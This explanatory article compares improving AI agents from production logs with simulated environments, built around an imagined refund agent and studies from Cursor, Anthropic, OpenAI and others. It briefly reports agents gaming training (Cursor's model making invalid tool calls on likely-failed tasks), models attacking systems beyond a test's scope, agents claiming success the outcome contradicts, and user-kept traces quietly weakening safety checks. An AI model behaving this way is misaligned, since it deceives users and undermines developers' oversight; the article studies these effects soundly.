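# Improving AI agents from logged production interactions versus simulated environments

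## Agents, logged interactions and simulated environments

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, using tools such as a database, a browser or a terminal. Developers improve agents using logs from production, the live service where real users depend on what the agent does. They also use simulated environments, which are artificial settings with a task, a starting state, tools and a way to score the result, where mistakes have no real effect. Most developers use both, and the balance affects which failures they find before customers do.

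### A refund, step by step

Imagine an online shop whose customer-service agent can look up orders and pay refunds. Such products are already on sale: AWS's *Amazon Connect introduces agentic self-service* (2025) uses a customer phoning about an order as its example. In the imagined shop, a customer has bought a lamp for £40 and a kettle for £65 in one order, and the lamp has arrived broken. The conversation leaves this record:

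1. The customer writes that the lamp came broken and asks for the money back.
2. The model asks for an email address to confirm who is writing, and the customer supplies it.
3. The model calls a tool that finds customers by email. The tool returns a customer number and one recent order.
4. The model calls the order tool. The result lists the lamp, the kettle, both prices, the payment card and a delivery date six days ago.
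5. The model calls the refund tool with the order number and an amount, £105. The tool accepts.
6. The model tells the customer that the refund is on its way to the card.
7. The customer rates the conversation five out of five. The shop's database now holds a refund of £105.

This is a trace, the full record of one task, including user messages, model outputs, tool calls, tool results and the outcome. In this one, the agent mistakenly refunded the whole order for one broken lamp. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the outcome, which is the state the agent leaves behind, from what the agent tells the user at the end. For example, a flight-booking agent can say it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation. The star rating in step 7 is a feedback signal, which is anything in or after a trace that developers treat as a sign of success or failure.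 Here the rating suggests success despite the agent's mistake.

Errors like this are easy to miss when each step is checked on its own. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) includes a trace from a simulated shop that allowed one exchange per order. The customer began by asking for a couple of exchanges. The agent, running on GPT-4o, collected the details of a keyboard, asked for confirmation and exchanged it. It then turned to the thermostat from the same order, which the shop's rules no longer let it exchange. Every tool call up to that point had worked, including the keyboard exchange that ruled out the second one.

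### Model and harness

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) describes the loop that makes it an agent: software passes the model a prompt, carries out the action the model chooses, feeds back the result and repeats. The harness is everything around the model that makes this loop possible. In the shop, it includes the written instructions, the three tools, any notes stored from earlier conversations, and the permissions, such as a rule that a member of staff must approve refunds above £200. Gertler and colleagues are right to separate instructions from permissions, because the model may fail to follow an instruction, whereas code outside the model enforces a permission.

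Changing the harness alone can greatly change results. Gertler and colleagues cite a programming benchmark on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another, though on only 50 tasks and without equalising the computing each run used. A controlled comparison on 169 tasks provides stronger evidence. One package of harness changes increased the same model's complete solutions from 43 to 72. The harness can also affect safety results. OpenAI reported that in one evaluation, which it wrote after a security incident in July 2026, its models' tendency to attack systems outside the scope of the test could fall more than a hundredfold under a production harness and instructions. A test score therefore measures a model and a harness together, and a simulated test of the shop's agent is of little use if the tested version has different tools or instructions from the live one.

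### What developers can change

Once the shop's engineers find the £105 refund, they can change the agent's stored notes, its instructions and tools, or the model's weights, which are the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model responds. Chase (2026), in *Continual learning for AI agents*, describes the same three layers, but he calls the notes "context" and places them outside the harness. His company, LangChain, sells software for collecting traces, and he argues that changes at all three layers draw on traces.

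The quickest repair is a note such as "refund only the items the customer reports as faulty". The agent can write it during a conversation, or a scheduled job can extract it from a batch of recent traces, and it can apply to one user or to everyone. It helps only if the harness shows it to the model at the right moment and the model follows it. Changing a tool can enforce a rule more strictly. If the refund tool requires item numbers and calculates the sum from the order record, the model can no longer enter £105 for a £40 lamp, though it could still list the kettle by mistake. Retraining the weights can change behaviour in situations nobody wrote a rule for. Chase notes the standard risk of retraining, catastrophic forgetting, in which a model trained on new data tends to get worse at things it could already do.

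Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, write all of this as one update. Let θ stand for the weights and M for the lasting part of the harness, such as notes and skills. After task number t,

(θₜ, Mₜ) = U(θₜ₋₁, Mₜ₋₁, Hₜ)

where Hₜ is the history so far (every task, starting state, trace and piece of feedback) and U is the learning method. Some methods change only M, some only θ, and some both.

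### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is a common way to change a model's weights from experience. It makes actions more likely when they led to a high reward and less likely when they led to a low one. In the standard setup, as described in *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), an agent observes a state, picks an action according to its policy, and receives a reward and a new state. The goal is to find the policy that collects the most reward over the long run. For a language model, the state is the text so far, the action is the next piece of text, and the policy is the probability the model assigns to each possible next piece. The shop's agent might work through thousands of refund conversations, earning 1 when the final database is right and 0 otherwise, while training shifts its probabilities towards what it did in the successful ones. This reward gives little information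 because it scores the whole conversation, so a 0 for the refund trace does not single out step 5. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* compares this to learning chess without a coach, where the player finds out who won each game but not which moves decided it.

It also matters which version of the agent produced the data. On-policy data come from the version that developers are training or assessing, and off-policy data come from a different one. Suppose the shop's March agent always asked for an email address, but the April agent asks for an order number. The March logs contain no replies to the new question. Over a long task, the mismatch can grow. Thinking Machines describes how this happens when a model learns by imitating a stronger one. If the learner makes an early mistake that the stronger model never makes, it ends up in situations its training data do not cover and makes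 further mistakes. Every update to an agent makes its existing production logs off-policy. This is one reason the coding company Cursor retrains and redeploys a model as often as every five hours, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. In a simulated environment, developers can run the new version to produce on-policy data.

### Two sources of experience

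| | Production | Simulated environment |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Real people with their own aims | Often a language model playing the user |
| Systems | Live orders and payments | A copy or imitation that developers can reset |
| Direct cost of a mistake | Money, time or trust | Computing time |
| Attempts at one task | Usually one | As many as the developer pays for |
| Range of tasks | Whatever users bring | Whatever someone built |
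| Evidence of success | Feedback signals, where users leave any | A verifier: a program or model that decides whether the attempt succeeded |

Most production actions are less serious than a wrong payment. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through the company's API. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 0.8%, or roughly 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. These figures are rough because Anthropic's own model classified each call in isolation, and some of the calls may have come from simulations.

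Many reinforcement learning methods can't learn from only one attempt per task. They run the same task several times and give each attempt an "advantage", its score minus the group's average. With a single attempt, the average equals the score, so the advantage is zero. Other methods can learn from single attempts, but Tan and colleagues found that these face what they call an exploration bottleneck. The feedback may show that a result was poor without providing a better one to learn from, and the user has already moved on. Their evidence about deployment comes from a simulation in which two small models worked on a stream of 3,800 office and AI-research tasks, and a language model with a hidden marking scheme took the user's place.

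Repeating a task also shows how reliable an agent is. The retail half of τ-bench has 500 invented customers, 1,000 orders and 115 tasks, and a program checks the final database against the one correct result. Yao and colleagues could therefore reset the simulated shop and run each task many times. GPT-4o, a model long since superseded, succeeded on about 61% of single attempts but had only about a 25% chance of succeeding on all eight of eight attempts. If every task had been equally hard, that chance would have been about 2% (0.61 to the eighth power), so the agent must have been dependable on some tasks and poor on others. A production log with one attempt per customer cannot show this variation directly, though an analyst could look for it by grouping similar requests.

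A simulation covers less than production does because its builders can copy only what they know about. *RAISE*, a framework for training business agents through simulated experience, describes learning directly in production as "risky and often infeasible", so it copies the target service's tools, data formats, user behaviour and company policies. The £105 refund never occurs in the simulated shop if no task there involves an order with one broken item and one sound one.

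### Detection, correction and cost

People comparing the two sources often conflate whether a method can detect a failure, whether it can correct the failure, and who bears the burden of finding it.

The shop's log contains all the information the agent had about the overpayment, but the customer was pleased and no tool returned an error, so a person or program has to compare the refund with the complaint to detect the mistake. Even then the log may not settle the matter, because the kettle could have been faulty too and the customer might have told a member of staff by phone. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies of agent logs and concluded that detailed logs do not necessarily provide sufficient evidence. In the simulated shop, the verifier has the right answer to every task and would catch the extra £65 at once, provided that somebody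 had written that task.

Correcting a failure is a separate skill from finding it. An engineer who reads one trace can sometimes fix the refund tool in an afternoon without retraining the model. A learning algorithm given a thousand one-star ratings may still have no example of good behaviour to copy. Repairs can also cause new failures. An agent that learns from the overpayment might start refusing legitimate refunds for whole orders, and Anthropic warns that teams without repeatable tests get stuck in loops where fixing one production failure creates others. Simulated tasks make it easy to recheck the old cases after each change.

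Anthropic lists "no user impact" among the advantages of automated tests, and describes production monitoring as reactive because problems reach users before the developer knows about them. In the running example the shop loses £65, but if the agent had refunded too little, the customer would have lost money instead. Tan and colleagues include such early failures in their measure of success. They average the learning agent's gain over a frozen copy of the original across every task in the stream, so tasks it handled badly while still learning count as much as those it handled well afterwards. A score from the end of training would leave out the early failures. Simulation requires the developer to build and maintain an environment, and it does not remove the risk to users. Anthropic adds that automated tests create false confidence when they do not match real usage, and the failures they miss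 then reach customers.

### Using both

Most developers use both logged interactions and simulated environments. Anthropic advises teams to begin a test suite with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures, and to keep monitoring production after launch. Cursor trains its coding model mainly in simulated environments but adds real-user feedback because, according to Jackson and colleagues, the user is much harder to simulate than the computer. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) describes the general pattern as a cycle in which an agent learns during each deployment, learns more from the collected data between deployments, and is then redeployed.

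Some methods combine production data with simulated environments. Tan and colleagues save the starting state of each live task, run extra attempts in isolated copies of it, and score those attempts using the one piece of user feedback as a reference. Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, reconstruct an environment from old traces of a system that is no longer accessible. Across nine environments, the actions that agents chose in these reconstructions stayed valid in the real system more often than actions chosen in conventional simulations that rely on prompting a language model.

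Logged interactions and simulated environments are therefore best compared by what each contributes when they are used together. In the shop, the log contained a mistake that nobody had thought to test for. Developers can then run the repaired agent fifty times on a simulated copy of the same order and check whether it refunds £40 each time, with no customer waiting for the answer.

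## How logged interactions are turned into changes to an agent

To improve an agent from its logs, developers record traces, derive feedback signals from them, choose which part of the agent to change, make the change, test the new version and release it. The new version then produces the traces for the next round.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | A live conversation | A trace labelled with the agent's version | Missing tool results or labels |
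| Derive a signal | Traces, and what users did afterwards | A score, verdict or correction | Signals that are absent, late or wrong |
| Choose a target | Scored traces and the current harness | A decision to change notes, instructions, tools or weights | A wrong diagnosis |
| Make the change | The diagnosis and example traces | A candidate version | A repair that fits only those examples |
| Test | The candidate and a test suite | A decision to release or reject | Failures that no test covers |
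| Release | The approved version | Traces from the new version | Harm to users, and older logs that no longer match the agent |

### From trace to feedback signal

A trace is much more useful if it records which version of the agent produced it. The example code in OpenAI's *Build an Agent Improvement Loop with Traces, Evals, and Codex* (2026) writes each model call and tool call to a file as one line, with inputs, outputs, times, any error and the version of the harness. Without that version number, the engineers at the imagined shop could not tell whether the £105 refund came from today's refund tool or from one they replaced last week. OpenAI notes that its hosted trace service may be unavailable to organisations with zero data retention, so the example keeps its traces in a local file.

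Feedback signals vary in how much information they carry. A verdict records only whether the task succeeded or failed, as when a customer confirms that a problem is solved or a member of staff approves a draft. A correction also contains the right answer, as when a closed support ticket records what staff eventually did. For the refund trace, the verdict would be "wrong" and the correction would be "refund £40, for the lamp". Many users give neither. Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs*, contrast search engines, which learn from clicks on particular results, with language models, whose users often just leave or make one remark about the whole answer.

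The choice of which traces to exclude also affects what the agent learns. Cursor at first discarded traces with invalid tool calls, and Jackson and colleagues report that its model learned to make such calls on tasks it would probably fail.

### Choosing what to change

The same bad trace can call for different repairs, depending on what caused the failure. In OpenAI's example, the instructions for the analysis stage are to compare each failure with the current harness. The harness may lack the requirement that the agent failed to meet, the agent may not reliably follow a requirement that is already there, or the software may have a defect.

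If the shop's instructions don't cover orders in which only one item is broken, an engineer can add a rule. If the rule is already there and the agent ignored it, repeating it is unlikely to help much, and a stricter refund tool or retraining is more likely to work. If the order tool failed to return the item prices, retraining would waste money because the agent never had the information it needed.

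Retraining also costs more than writing a note. A note can come from one conversation, whereas retraining requires computing infrastructure. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) point out in *Learning on the Job* that every update also needs a new round of evaluation and safety checks, and they conclude that many organisations cannot afford retraining. Their employer, the Memory Company, makes a memory system for agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

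### Stored notes

Tablan and colleagues tested how much an agent can gain from notes alone, with its weights fixed. The agent worked for a simulated bank in a newer part of τ-bench, with GPT-5.2 playing the customers. A program graded nearly all tasks by comparing the final database with the correct one. The agent had to search about 700 policy documents for the bank's rules. The test is hard, as published results for leading models were around 25% on single attempts, and the best reached only about 40% even with the necessary documents in the prompt.

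After each conversation, the agent received feedback and wrote one note in the form "when a customer is in this situation, then do this". The harness did not save notes that the agent tried to write during a conversation, because a confident mistake could mislead it later. To use a note, the agent had to search for it. The harness gave a reminder with the customer's first message but never inserted notes itself.

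One version of the agent kept no notes. A second learned from verdicts, and after a failure it could record only what to avoid. After each failure, the third also received a correction, which was the full sequence of actions that would have solved the task. Each version attempted all 97 tasks once per round, for four rounds.

| Model | Feedback | Success on single attempts | Tasks solved at least once | Success on the next attempt after a success |
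|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | None | 6.4% | 13 | – |
| Mistral Large | Verdicts | 10.3% | 16 | 88% |
| Mistral Large | Corrections | 17.0% | 32 | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None | 24.8% | 40 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Corrections | 39.7% | 62 | 83% |

Verdicts raised Mistral Large's success to 1.6 times the baseline, and corrections raised it to 2.6 times. Without notes, the model never solved 84 of the 97 tasks. It solved 22 of those 84 with corrections, but only 5 with verdicts. A verdict doesn't contain the answer, so the agent still has to find a solution on its own before it can write one down.

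The apparent advantage of verdicts in the last column may arise because the two versions succeeded on different tasks. Corrections led to successes on many tasks that the model could not solve alone, and those successes are probably harder to repeat. Notes can also give the wrong guidance when a new situation only resembles the old one. Still, there was little sign that notes made the model fail at tasks it could already solve. Of the 13 tasks Mistral Large could solve without notes, it still solved 11 with verdicts and 10 with corrections, and Tablan and colleagues attributed losses of that size to chance.

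The results for first attempts are less encouraging. By late in the first round, the memory held notes from most of the other tasks. The versions with notes solved 5 and 9 tasks in that round, and the version without them solved 6, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The notes helped when the same task came back, but there is no sign that they helped with new tasks. Tablan and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark, in which each task tends to depend on its own rule. A bank would gain more from such notes if its customers kept bringing the same problems.

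The agent had to do more than repeat stored answers, because the simulated customers worded their requests differently each time and it had to recognise the situation before it could apply a rule. The notes also worked for a different model. Mistral Large succeeded on 28.9% of attempts when it read notes that Sonnet 5 had written, compared with 17.0% while it was building up its own. Sonnet 5 also improved with Mistral Large's notes, from 24.8% to 31.4%.

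This feedback had no errors, because it came from the benchmark's own verifier. Real customers are less reliable, and few businesses have a verified sequence of actions for every failed conversation. The experiment by Tablan and colleagues shows that an agent can learn from verdicts and corrections when they are right, but it doesn't test how well the method works when some of them are wrong. They also ran each condition only once.

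### Instructions and tools

OpenAI's example changes the harness. Its agent reviews a company that an investor might buy. OpenAI invented the company and its files, and deliberately included contradictions. For instance, annual recurring revenue is $43.0 million in the board presentation but $36.9 million in the finance records. The harness already included instructions to prefer structured data such as the finance records, to cite a file for every important claim, and to run two checking programs before answering. The agent, running on GPT-5.5, answered five questions, producing five traces.

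Prewritten comments then took the place of a human expert. One comment was that two of the company's large customers belong to the same parent, which accounts for about a third of the company's revenue. Each comment listed points the answer must include and claims it must not make, a format that is easy to turn into a test. GPT-5.5 added its own observations and wrote five tests from all this material. A test could search the answer for particular words, and a model also graded the answer against a written standard.

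A package called HALO then analysed the harness, traces, comments, tests and test results together. It produced a ranked list of changes for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to make. One recommendation was to make the checking programs stricter. This addresses a weakness in the program that checks evidence, which counts a claim as supported whenever the cited file exists, regardless of its contents.

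HALO's top recommendation is more doubtful. It was to add a ledger of "canonical facts", such as revenue and how long the company's cash would last, along with rules about which sources to trust. If the ledger contains this company's figures, it will help with these five questions but not with questions about another company. The source rules would apply to other companies, but the harness already had a general version of them. A loop that draws on a handful of traces can easily produce repairs that fit only those traces.

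The example also ends before Codex changes anything, so it doesn't show that the loop improved this agent. All five tests passed, but GPT-5.5 had written them from the same five answers they graded. OpenAI explains that to check a future version, the developer must connect the tests to the changed agent instead of the recorded answers. It would also be sensible to confirm that the old version fails, because if the old agent passes a test for the £105 refund, that test can't show that the repair worked.

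### Weights

Cursor trains Composer, its coding model, on interactions with real programmers. Software on the user's side records how people respond to the model, and other systems turn those responses into rewards. Each training cycle uses billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from interactions with the current version. Training adjusts all the model's weights based on the rewards, and Cursor releases the new version if it passes its tests.

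The five-hour cycle keeps the data nearly on-policy. Even then, Jackson and colleagues explain, the rewards are so noisy that training needs very large batches to make progress. Off-policy data would make this harder still and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour beyond the point where it helps. Suppose users keep more of Composer's edits when the edits are short, so training on Monday's traces makes them shorter. Reusing those traces on Tuesday would shorten the edits further, even if users had started to find them too short, because only Tuesday's traces contain complaints about the new version.

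A five-hour cycle also requires users to respond quickly. Most interactions with Composer are short, and the model receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect this to change as agents start working unattended for hours. Feedback would then be rarer but clearer, since users would judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit. In other businesses the delay may be much longer. If the shop refunds a customer too little, the customer might not notice and complain until the next card statement, and by then a five-hour cycle would have replaced the agent dozens of times.

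Live feedback only supplements Composer's main training, which the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes as further pretraining followed by large-scale reinforcement learning. Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* adds that this work focused on closely emulating the real Cursor environment. For the next version, Composer 2.5, Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks, some built by deleting features from real codebases. The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor* reports that SpaceX has since completed a $60 billion purchase of Cursor. Bonifacic's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that the product is now called Grok Build and keeps its harness.

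### Learning from noisy logs

Cursor can average out a lot of noise over billions of tokens, but most developers have far less data, so they need a way to decide which complaints to learn from. Wang, Su and colleagues at Tsinghua University and TikTok built a system called UNO to do this. They tested it on models that answer requests in conversation, which is simpler than working through a task with tools.

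UNO discards conversations without a follow-up from the user. For the rest, a language model turns the user's remarks into rules. If a user complains that a news report about a scientific paper is too technical, the rules might be to use plain language and to emphasise the paper's effect on society. The model then rewrites its answer to follow the rules. Each log provides a pair of answers, the original and a better one, and UNO groups the pairs by type of request and type of rule.

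The hard part is deciding whether to trust a group. Feedback that differs greatly from what the model would have predicted could be valuable knowledge the model lacks, or nonsense. Wang, Su and colleagues argue that a system improving itself cannot, even in principle, tell which it is. UNO therefore measures the difference. The model predicts the rules for each request without seeing the user's remarks, and a second model scores how far the predicted rules are from the real ones.

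The reasoning behind this is Bayes' rule. Let α be the share of feedback that is good, and let r be how many times likelier good feedback is than noise to land close to the model's prediction. Then, among feedback that lands close,

share of noise = 1 / (1 + r × α/(1 − α))

If half of all feedback is good and r is 9, only 10% of the close feedback is noise. Wang, Su and colleagues assume that surprising feedback is about equally likely to be good or noise. In that case r is 1 and half of the surprising feedback is noise, the same share as in all feedback, so the measurement doesn't help the developer tell the two apart.

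The argument depends on noise being random. If users and the model share a mistaken belief, feedback that expresses it will be close to the prediction, and UNO will treat it as safe. For example, if both assume that a complaint about an order calls for a refund of the whole order, the £105 refund would easily pass this check.

When feedback is close to the prediction, UNO trains a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, to give better answers directly. It keeps the adapter only if a model given the users' rules rates the new answers as better often enough. When feedback is surprising, or the adapter fails this check, UNO instead trains a critic to predict what a user would complain about, and the original model uses those predictions to revise its draft. With this revision step, answers take 1.5 to 1.8 times as long on average.

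Most of the evidence on UNO comes from MemoryBench, a benchmark with simulated users. UNO improved both models tested in all four groups of tasks, though some gains were under one point on a 100-point scale. Ordinary training on the same pairs of answers gave inconsistent results. With Qwen3-8B, it improved two groups and made two worse. With phi-4, one standard method cut the score on tasks with long inputs and short answers from 46 to 33, while UNO raised it to 53. UNO also beat the alternatives on logs of real people's conversations with other models. In that test, a model judged whether the answers had improved, and no real user saw the new answers.

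Wang, Su and colleagues also gave Qwen3-8B the rules as retrieved notes, without any training. On the two groups of tasks they tested this way, the model did worse than with no notes. The UNO test used new requests, while the bank's tasks in Tablan and colleagues' experiment came back four times, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. Together, the two experiments suggest that notes help an agent remember a recurring problem but are a poor way for it to acquire a general skill.

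### A reward nobody wrote

Many developers would retrain a model more simply, by keeping the conversations that went well and training the model to imitate them. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) proved that this is equivalent to reinforcement learning, though it may sound safer because nobody has to design a reward.

The proof is short. Suppose an agent produces N traces and users keep N₊ of them. Give each trace a reward R, which is 1 if users kept it and 0 if they did not. For each trace i, let gᵢ be the change to the weights that would make that trace more likely. REINFORCE, one of the basic methods of reinforcement learning, multiplies each gᵢ by its reward and takes the average:

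REINFORCE update = (1/N) × the sum of Rᵢgᵢ over all traces

Every discarded trace has a reward of 0 and drops out. That leaves the sum of gᵢ over the kept traces, divided by N. Imitation training uses the same sum, but divides it by the number of traces it trains on:

imitation update = (1/N₊) × the sum of gᵢ over the kept traces

The first update is therefore N₊/N times the second. If users keep 600 traces out of 1,000, the REINFORCE step is 0.6 times as long and points in the same direction. Developers set the step length themselves, so the difference doesn't matter in practice.

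The match is exact for traces from the current version. Traces from earlier versions add a term to the REINFORCE update, in which each trace's weight depends on how likely the old and new versions were to produce it.

Training on the conversations users kept is reinforcement learning in which the reward is whatever made users keep them. Suppose the shop retrains its agent on all five-star conversations. The £105 refund is among them, so training makes the agent more likely to refund too much, just as if an engineer had written a reward for pleasing customers. An engineer might have noticed the problem by reading a written reward, but here the shop would have to infer the reward from the five-star conversations.

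Corrêa and colleagues worry particularly that a hidden reward could work against safety training. In the shop, some customers might give up when the agent asks them to confirm who they are. Conversations without the identity check would be more likely to earn five stars, so each round of retraining would weaken the check a little without anyone deciding to remove it. Biases in what people keep could also build up from one version to the next.

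Users' interactions with a model can affect later models even when no one deliberately sets up a process for this. People tend to post a model's output online when it has worked for them, and developers collect text from the web to train later models. Corrêa and colleagues give the example of GPT-3.5, which was trained on web text collected after GPT-3's release, including text that people had produced with GPT-3.

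Corrêa and colleagues ran their experiments without users. A small model, Qwen3 4B, attempted 1,000 puzzles in each of three planning domains, and a program kept only the valid solutions. The researchers trained the next version on those solutions and repeated the process five times. In Blocksworld, where the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks, the average number of solved puzzles rose from 52 to 154. When they trained on all the attempts without filtering, the average reached only 79, even though the last version had 4,017 traces to learn from instead of 356. Filtering therefore had a large effect, but the program never misjudged which plans were valid, so the experiments do not measure how much damage a misleading hidden reward would do.

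### Testing and release

Before releasing a new version of an agent, developers run it on a test suite to check whether the change has broken anything. Cursor uses several suites, including CursorBench, its own benchmark of real software engineering work, and releases a version only if there are no significant regressions.

Notes are often added without this step. In the bank experiment, an automatic process screened new notes for malicious or low-quality content and merged duplicates, but nobody ran the agent through a test suite before a note became available. Skipping that test is part of why notes are a quick repair, but it also means a bad rule can affect the next customer within minutes.

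Developers must also decide who approves a change. OpenAI suggests that a person review each one at first, and that developers can automate more of the process as they come to trust their tests. In the fully automatic version, Codex periodically checks for new recommendations and implements them, and the system deploys the result. Only the tests then protect users from a bad change, and if a model also wrote those tests from the agent's own traces, they may miss the same problems the agent does.

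Small test suites can detect only large failures. Suppose the shop's agent succeeds on 90% of 100 test tasks, and the new version's true success rate is 87%. With one independent run of each version, chance typically moves the difference between their scores by about 4 percentage points, so the suite will often miss the decline. Repeating the tasks many times would make the comparison more precise, but only for the types of task in the suite.

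Cursor ran an A/B test to measure small effects on real work, giving different users different versions and comparing the results. The test ran in Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model for the user. With the retrained Composer 1.5, edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and users' waiting time fell by 10.3%.

These results come from real users doing real work, unlike those from the bank experiment and MemoryBench, but they are a company's account of its own product. Jackson and colleagues don't give the number of users or a margin of error, or say whether the first two figures are percentage points or relative changes. Users may also have complained less partly because the model was faster. A programmer can keep an edit that contains a bug, so the figures are better evidence that users were slightly more satisfied than that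 the code was more often correct.

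## What logs reveal, what they miss and how user feedback can mislead

### What logs do well

Production logs can show failures that nobody thought to test for. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 incidents over about eight weeks in a personal assistant that ran around 40 scheduled jobs and sent the results to its owner. The software had 4,286 automated tests and 827 other checks, which kept passing during most of the incidents. In one case, a component couldn't find a file because the installation process had put it in an unexpected folder. The tests were written for the same wrong folder layout as the component, so they passed. Wu reviewed 15 of the incidents and found that the 827 checks had prevented none of them but could stop 87% from recurring.

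Logs also show changes in what users ask for. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Claude that could lead people to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. They called this "disempowerment potential". Among more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, sensitive subjects such as relationships and health became more common. Disempowerment potential also rose within those subjects, so the change of subject doesn't fully explain the increase, and the logs don't show what does. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started giving ratings. Better models may also have drawn fewer complaints about basic mistakes, which would make other conversations a larger share of those rated.

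Broken tools and repeated complaints are easier to interpret. If the imagined shop's courier changes its tracking service overnight, the order tool returns errors in hundreds of conversations, and an engineer can see the pattern by morning. If forty customers in a week complain that the agent asked twice for their email address, the shop has a good idea of what to fix. A simulated shop would show neither problem until someone updated it.

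### Finding failures in a large log

A busy service produces far more traces than its staff can read, so developers need a way to choose which to read. The easiest is to search for error codes, but some tools fail without producing one. For example, a fault might make an order tool return the same empty list it returns for a customer with no orders. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) measured such failures in 15 real services. Even when the harness attached a warning to a suspect result, agents tended to give a number anyway. A short instruction allowing them to answer "cannot be determined" cut the rate of wrong answers after a warning from 70.1% to 18.2%.

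Developers can also search for messages in which users correct the agent, such as "no, only the lamp was broken". Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, tested how well a model finds them. They labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations from two public collections, then asked GPT-4o-mini to do the same. Of the messages it marked as feedback, 61% were feedback, and it found only 36% of all the feedback. A current model would probably do better than GPT-4o-mini, which is small and old. But the task is hard for people too, because a message like "could you label the y-axis?" can be a complaint about the last chart or the next request.

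Clustering groups similar conversations so that people can read one summary per group. Sharma and colleagues used it to study users who had become dependent on Claude, and reduced 3,850 conversations to 70 descriptions without any researcher reading a user's messages. The summaries did not always match the conversations. One group meant for users who treated the model as an authority also contained users who made the model call them "Master". Clustering works best for common patterns. The refund trace would probably end up in a large group described as "refunds for damaged items, completed".

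A model can also grade each trace. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used models to grade 100,000 conversations from WildChat, whose users got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for letting researchers publish their conversations. When two models read the conversations directly, they agreed on the type of failure, if any, 86% of the time. Potts and Sudhof then had models tag each turn with signals such as "user expresses frustration", and the graders judged each conversation from a report of those tags without seeing the text. Agreement rose to 94%, though two models that agree can still both be wrong.

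It also matters what the developer asks the grader to judge, because a grader that estimates customer satisfaction will miss any mistake the customer misses. *GAUGE* (2026) includes a trace from a simulated shop in which a customer wanted all of his pending T-shirt orders changed to a purple V-neck. The agent told him that the changes were complete, and he left satisfied. Two automated measures of satisfaction gave the conversation 7 out of 7, and a panel of people gave it 5.5. But the agent had made only 12 of the 13 necessary tool calls correctly, so one order never changed, and only the verifier caught the mistake.

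### One failure in 10,000 traces

Even an accurate grader produces mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose the shop has 10,000 traces, and in one of them the agent gave a customer's home address to a stranger. The grader flags 99% of real failures (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1% of good traces (its false-positive rate). On average, the results are:

| | Real failure | Good trace | Total |
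|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 0.99 | 99.99 | 100.98 |
| Not flagged | 0.01 | 9,899.01 | 9,899.02 |
| Total | 1 | 9,999 | 10,000 |

The grader flags about 101 traces, and about one of those flags is real. In general, if p is the share of traces with a failure, s is the sensitivity and f is the false-positive rate, then

share of flags that are real = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

If one trace in 20 contained a failure, 84% of the same grader's flags would be correct, only because there would be more failures to find.

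Reading 101 traces is still much better than reading 10,000, so the grader is useful if a person checks its flags. It is much less useful if the shop trains directly on the flags, because about 99% of the "bad" examples would be good conversations. False alarms also increase with volume, so a service with a million traces a day would get about 10,000 of them daily.

A second check helps if its mistakes are unrelated to the first grader's. With the same error rates, it would reduce the 101 flags to about two, one real and one false. Another language model reading the same trace is likely to make some of the same mistakes, so it will usually help less. A program that compares the address the agent disclosed with the customer's account would be more independent.

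Rates this low occur in practice. Anthropic found severe potential for users to act against their own values in about 1 in 6,000 conversations. A classifier with a 1% false-positive rate would have flagged at least about 1 in 100, so Anthropic's false-positive rate must have been far lower than the shop's. But if Anthropic's classifier wrongly flagged even 1 conversation in 12,000, half of the cases it found would be false positives.

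Graders are also software and can fail. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), a follow-up to Wu's study, describes an automated observer that checks the assistant's output for problems. During development, the observer had ten silent failures. It contaminated its own evidence file, and it twice confidently but wrongly attributed faults to a mechanism it was supposed to guard.

### Failures nobody complains about

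Potts and Sudhof's graders found failures in 62,557 of the 100,000 conversations. In 79% of those, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. Another 12% were clearly visible from the user's reaction, and the other 9% were mixed. The most common pattern was the "walkaway", which *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) defines as the user disengaging with the goal unresolved. In another common pattern, the "confidence trap", the model confidently gives a wrong answer and the user accepts it.

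The 79% figure needs some care because in 63% of the conversations the user sent only one message, so there was no later message in which to complain. Among longer conversations, the share of invisible failures was 50%, which is a better guide to how often users who continue a conversation don't mention a failure. The conversations also date from 2023 and 2024 and were with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

To update the result, Potts and Sudhof had four newer models answer 2,000 of the old messages. Failures fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most were still invisible by the same definition. This is good evidence that mistakes have become rarer, but it can't show whether people today notice more or fewer of them, because no user saw the new answers.

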